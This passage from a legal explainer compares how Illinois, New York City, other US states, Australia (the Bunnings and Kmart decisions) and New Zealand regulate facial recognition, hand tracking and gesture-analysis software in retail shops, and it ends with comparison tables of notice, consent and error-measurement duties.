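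The state then amended the Act so that repeated scans of one person by the same method count as a single violation. A person can now recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for an intentional one, according to Reed Smith's *The Clay decision*. On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the new limit to cases that were already pending. The court saw the amendment as changing the remedy but not the standards of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026).

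Shops have the most to gain from this change because their customers return, and scanning a weekly shopper no longer counts as 52 violations a year. But a chain that negligently scanned 10,000 people could still owe them a total of $10 million.

### Does tracking a hand count as scanning it?

Lawsuits over Amazon's checkout-free shops are testing how far the Illinois Act reaches beyond faces. *Amazon Hit with Biometric Privacy Class Action Over ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology* describes a class action filed in September 2023, alleging that the shops collected customers' face and hand geometry and voiceprints without permission. A related suit concerns shops at Chicago's Midway Airport. Wood (2024) reports in *Amazon Can't 'Just Walk Out' On BIPA Claims* that in November 2024 a federal judge let most of both suits go ahead, dismissing only a claim of unlawful profit against the airport shops' operator.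 At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if proven, would break the law.

Amazon denies that it collects biometric identifiers. Its engineer Tian Lan told the court that the software follows products "using the location of hand as an anchor" and does not identify people by their hands. Biometric Update's *Amazon ordered to share ‘limited source code’ in biometric data privacy dispute* argues that the system must still connect each product to a specific person, or customers would pay for each other's shopping.

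Both could be right. A system can work out who took a yoghurt from positions alone, as the checkpoint software did with bags. But if it measures the hand's shape to find the hand in the picture, the plaintiffs can argue that this is a scan of hand geometry, whatever Amazon uses it for. In Zellmer v. Meta (2024), a case about faces in photographs, the Ninth Circuit held that the Act covers only measurements that can identify someone. That reading would help Amazon, but it does not bind a court in Chicago.

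So the answer may depend on the code. In March 2026 the court ordered Amazon to hand over a limited part of it. In May a magistrate judge let the company withhold the version its developers work on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Won’t Have to Turn Over All of Its ‘Just Walk Out’* (2026). The exchange of evidence was due to continue into August, and there does not seem to be a ruling yet on whether hand tracking counts.

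Self-checkouts raise the same issue. In August 2025 a customer, Benjamin Jankowski, sued Home Depot in Illinois after he saw a green box around his face on a self-checkout screen. The box shows that software had found a face, which is simpler than measuring one. The case does not seem to have produced a ruling on the difference. Illinois suits from 2024 against Walmart and Target, covered in Biometric Update's *Déjà vu BIPA lawsuits filed against Walmart, Target*, do not seem to concern self-checkouts.

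### New York's signs and body shape

Body shape is not on the Illinois list, but it may fall under New York City's 2021 law, whose list of examples ends with "any other identifying characteristic". Shops do not need anyone's consent to collect such data. But they must put a clear sign near every customer entrance and may not sell the data, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2023).

In March 2023 Alfredo Perez sued Amazon after buying $13.17 worth of groceries in one of its Manhattan shops. He claimed that the shop had identified him by the shape and size of his body and tracked everything he picked up and put back. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group that backed the suit, says Amazon had posted no sign for more than a year. Amazon replied that it collected biometric data only from customers who chose to pay with their palm.

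The suit ended in June 2023 without a decision. *Legal Brief*, a lawyer's column, suggests that the plaintiff's side may have found Amazon's defences too strong, but Perez soon reappeared in a similar suit against Amazon and Starbucks in Seattle. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Starbucks Largely Defeat Lawsuit Over Biometric Scans* (2024), the judge dismissed all the claims against Starbucks and most of those against Amazon in July 2024. Starbucks had not deployed the system itself, and some plaintiffs had sued without first giving Amazon the 30 days the law allows to put up a missing sign. Both sides later agreed to end the rest of the case permanently, according to Baker Botts' *Amazon and Starbucks Escape Biometric Privacy Class Action in Federal Court*.

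Neither case seems to have settled whether body shape counts. The 30-day rule makes a clear answer less likely, since a shop can avoid a suit over a missing sign by putting one up. The law probably doesn't cover gesture software at all, because it exempts video that no software uses to identify people, as long as the shop shares it with no one but the police.

### From a ban to almost no rule

Rules vary elsewhere in the United States. Portland, Oregon, has banned businesses from using face matching in places open to the public since 2021. Colorado, like Illinois, requires consent. In California, a shop only has to tell customers that it uses face matching. According to KQED, customers there can opt out by staying away or by asking the company to delete their data, though those who ask for deletion have already passed the camera.

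Washington State places few limits on face recognition in shops. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) opens in a building in downtown Spokane that scans the face of everyone who walks in, and describes the technology as "virtually unregulated" in the state. A 2017 state biometric law requires notice or consent before a company adds people to a database for a commercial purpose. But the law exempts security purposes, and its definition of those begins with preventing shoplifting, so a shop can add suspected thieves without notice or consent.

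### The retailers' case

Retailers argue that strict rules would deprive them of tools that protect people as well as stock. The National Retail Federation, the main American retailers' association, says in *Balancing privacy and AI legislation with retail safety technology* (2026) that broad limits on biometric data could stop shops from finding a lost or abducted child or recognising a returning violent offender. It also objects that chains have to follow different notice and consent rules in each state. It accepts that the industry needs strong governance, because customers cannot change their faces as they can a password.

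The point about consent is the strongest, because thieves will not agree to let a shop recognise them. A consent rule for watchlists is therefore a ban in practice, and legislators who want such a rule should defend it as a ban. The objection to differing state rules is also fair, but a federal law with a duty to count errors would answer it as well as a weak one would. The federation's examples depend on recognising a particular person, so they do little to justify gesture software or the tracking of every item.

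### Bunnings and the 4.17 milliseconds

Australia's best-known case concerns Bunnings, a chain of very large hardware shops. Between 2018 and 2021 it used live face matching in 62 of its shops. The system compared every visitor's face with a watchlist of people whom Bunnings connected with violence, threats, organised theft or similar conduct. An employee checked each match. If a face did not match, the system deleted the data after an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

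Australian law generally requires consent before a company collects biometric data to identify people. Exceptions include cases where the company reasonably believes it has to collect the data to deal with a serious threat to safety or with unlawful activity. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, decided that Bunnings did not qualify for an exception. Her reasons, as summarised in Bird & Bird's *Face value*, were that the cameras had scanned hundreds of thousands of people covertly and indiscriminately, including children, and would not have helped against an attacker in a balaclava.

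On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can replace a regulator's decision with its own, overturned that part. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings’ use of facial recognition technology*, the tribunal found in Bunnings' favour on whether face matching was suitable for dealing with repeat offenders, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefit.

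The two decisions differ partly because Kind asked whether the scanning was necessary, while the tribunal asked whether Bunnings could reasonably believe that it was. Squire Patton Boggs' *Bunnings v OAIC* argues that Kind had in effect demanded proof and focused on unusual cases such as masked offenders. The tribunal was satisfied with evidence of how the system had worked against repeat offenders. It also gave weight to the size of the shops, their several entrances, and the axes and drills on their shelves.

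The Commissioner therefore considered it disproportionate to scan everyone to find a few people, while the tribunal considered it acceptable, mainly because it thought the almost instant deletion reduced the harm to everyone else. The tribunal still called face matching "a significant intrusion", according to the *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision* from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), where Kind works.

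The tribunal ruled against Bunnings on other points. It agreed that holding an image of a face for 4.17 milliseconds counts as collecting it, and so does turning it into a string of numbers. It also agreed that the chain had not told customers properly. Some signs mentioned only video surveillance, and others said that this "may include facial recognition", according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Facial recognition and privacy*. The tribunal also found that Bunnings should have carried out a formal risk assessment before it started using the technology.

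Kind did not appeal, but she told retailers to treat the decision as a case study and not as a green light. Critics at Monash University fear that shops will take it as permission anyway (*Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*). The reasoning supports a small clothes shop much less than a warehouse that sells axes, but nobody checks a shop's reasons before it turns the cameras on.

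### Kmart's refund counter

Kmart, an Australian discount chain, used face matching in 28 shops between 2020 and 2022 to catch people who claimed refunds dishonestly. In August 2025 Kind found that the company had broken the law, in OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited* (2025). The system scanned everyone who came in. She judged that it was of limited use against refund fraud and that less intrusive methods were available. She denied that her two decisions together amounted to a ban, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s OAIC rules on Kmart’s use of facial recognition*.

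The tribunal is also reviewing this decision, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026). Kmart has the harder case because a dishonest refund costs money but threatens nobody, and it takes place at a counter where staff can ask for a receipt. If Kmart wins, almost any large retailer could argue for scanning its customers.

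Australia's consent rule does not cover gesture software, because biometric data is sensitive there only when the purpose is to verify or identify someone automatically. The ordinary privacy rules still apply. After Bunnings, a supplier would struggle to argue that deleting each clip within a second means it collects no data.

In its current guide, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the OAIC expects shops to have a process for assessing false positives and to review regularly whether the system works. It does not require them to publish an error rate. From 10 December 2026, companies must also state in their privacy policies if software uses personal information to make, or help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. This duty extends beyond facial recognition, so it could cover a gesture alert that leads to a ban, though few shoppers read privacy policies.

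### New Zealand's code covers intentions

New Zealand has gone furthest in writing rules that cover behaviour as well as faces. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025) is binding, and has applied to new systems since 3 November 2025 and to older ones since 3 August 2026. The supermarket trial took place before the code existed.

A shop must meet four conditions before it collects biometric data. It must have a lawful purpose. The system must be necessary, meaning that it works and that no alternative with less risk to privacy would work as well. The shop must have reasonable safeguards. It must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the system is proportionate to its likely effects on people, including cultural effects on Māori.

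The last condition is unusual because the test depends on who benefits. A benefit to the public, or a clear benefit to the people scanned, only has to outweigh the privacy risk, but a private benefit to the company has to outweigh it "to a substantial degree". Protecting staff and customers from assault could well count as a public benefit. A shop that only wants to reduce minor theft would probably have to meet the higher standard.

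A shop that cannot yet show that its system is necessary may run a trial for up to six months, and extend it once by up to six more. It still needs the safeguards and has to consider proportionality from the first day. A trial suits gesture software, which lacks good evidence of effectiveness, but the code does not require comparison shops. The regulator's guide, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code* (2025), includes a worked example of a shop whose face matching passes the test.

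Besides identification, the code covers software that analyses people's bodies or movements to infer their health, emotions or intentions. One example in the guide is inferring an "intention to steal based on body and head posture". The code mostly bans such software. The exceptions include preventing a serious threat to someone's life or health, but not preventing theft.

There is an important gap. The code excludes gestures and movements that anyone could see without the software. The likely results for a shop are as follows, though no ruling seems to have tested them:

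| What the software reports | Likely position under the code |
|---|---|
| "This customer is on our watchlist" | Covered, and lawful if the shop meets the four conditions |
| "This customer's posture suggests an intention to steal" | Covered, and banned unless an exception applies |
| "A bottle went into a coat" | Probably not covered |
| "Person 12 put the yoghurt back", from positions alone | Probably not covered |
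| "This is the same person as on camera 3", from their walk or body shape | Possibly covered as identification |

Suppliers therefore have an even stronger incentive to move their products from the second row to the third than they do under the European AI Act, which lets a shop keep using second-row products if it meets extra duties. Having an employee confirm each alert does not exempt a product from New Zealand's code, which covers automated analysis even when a person is involved.

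The Privacy Act still covers whatever the code leaves out, so a shop that uses gesture software must at least have a lawful purpose for collecting the data and need it for that purpose.

The code requires a shop to take reasonable steps to ensure that its information is accurate before using it, and to take account of the risk that the system misidentifies some groups, including disabled people, more often than others. It sets no fixed error limit, but a shop would almost certainly have to count its mistakes to meet these requirements.

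Here is how the main rules compare:

| Place | Notice | Consent | Objection | Tracking without faces | Duty to measure errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | No general duty, but secrecy counted against Rite Aid | No | No | Open to a claim of unfairness | Only in the Rite Aid order |
| Illinois | In writing | In writing | Customers can refuse consent | Hand geometry covered, hand tracking in dispute, body shape probably not | No |
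| New York City | Sign at the entrance | No | No | "Any other identifying characteristic", untested for body shape | No |
| California | Yes | No | Customers can ask for deletion | Covered if used to identify people | No specific duty |
| Washington State | Not for theft prevention | Not for theft prevention | No | Same exemption | No |
| Australia | Yes | Yes for face matching, with exceptions | No general right | Ordinary privacy rules, unless used to identify people | Reviews expected in guidance |
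| New Zealand | Clear and conspicuous, with exceptions | No | No general right, but shops must mention any alternative | Inferring intentions mostly banned, visible gestures excluded | No set measure, but the system must work and shops must take steps to ensure accuracy |
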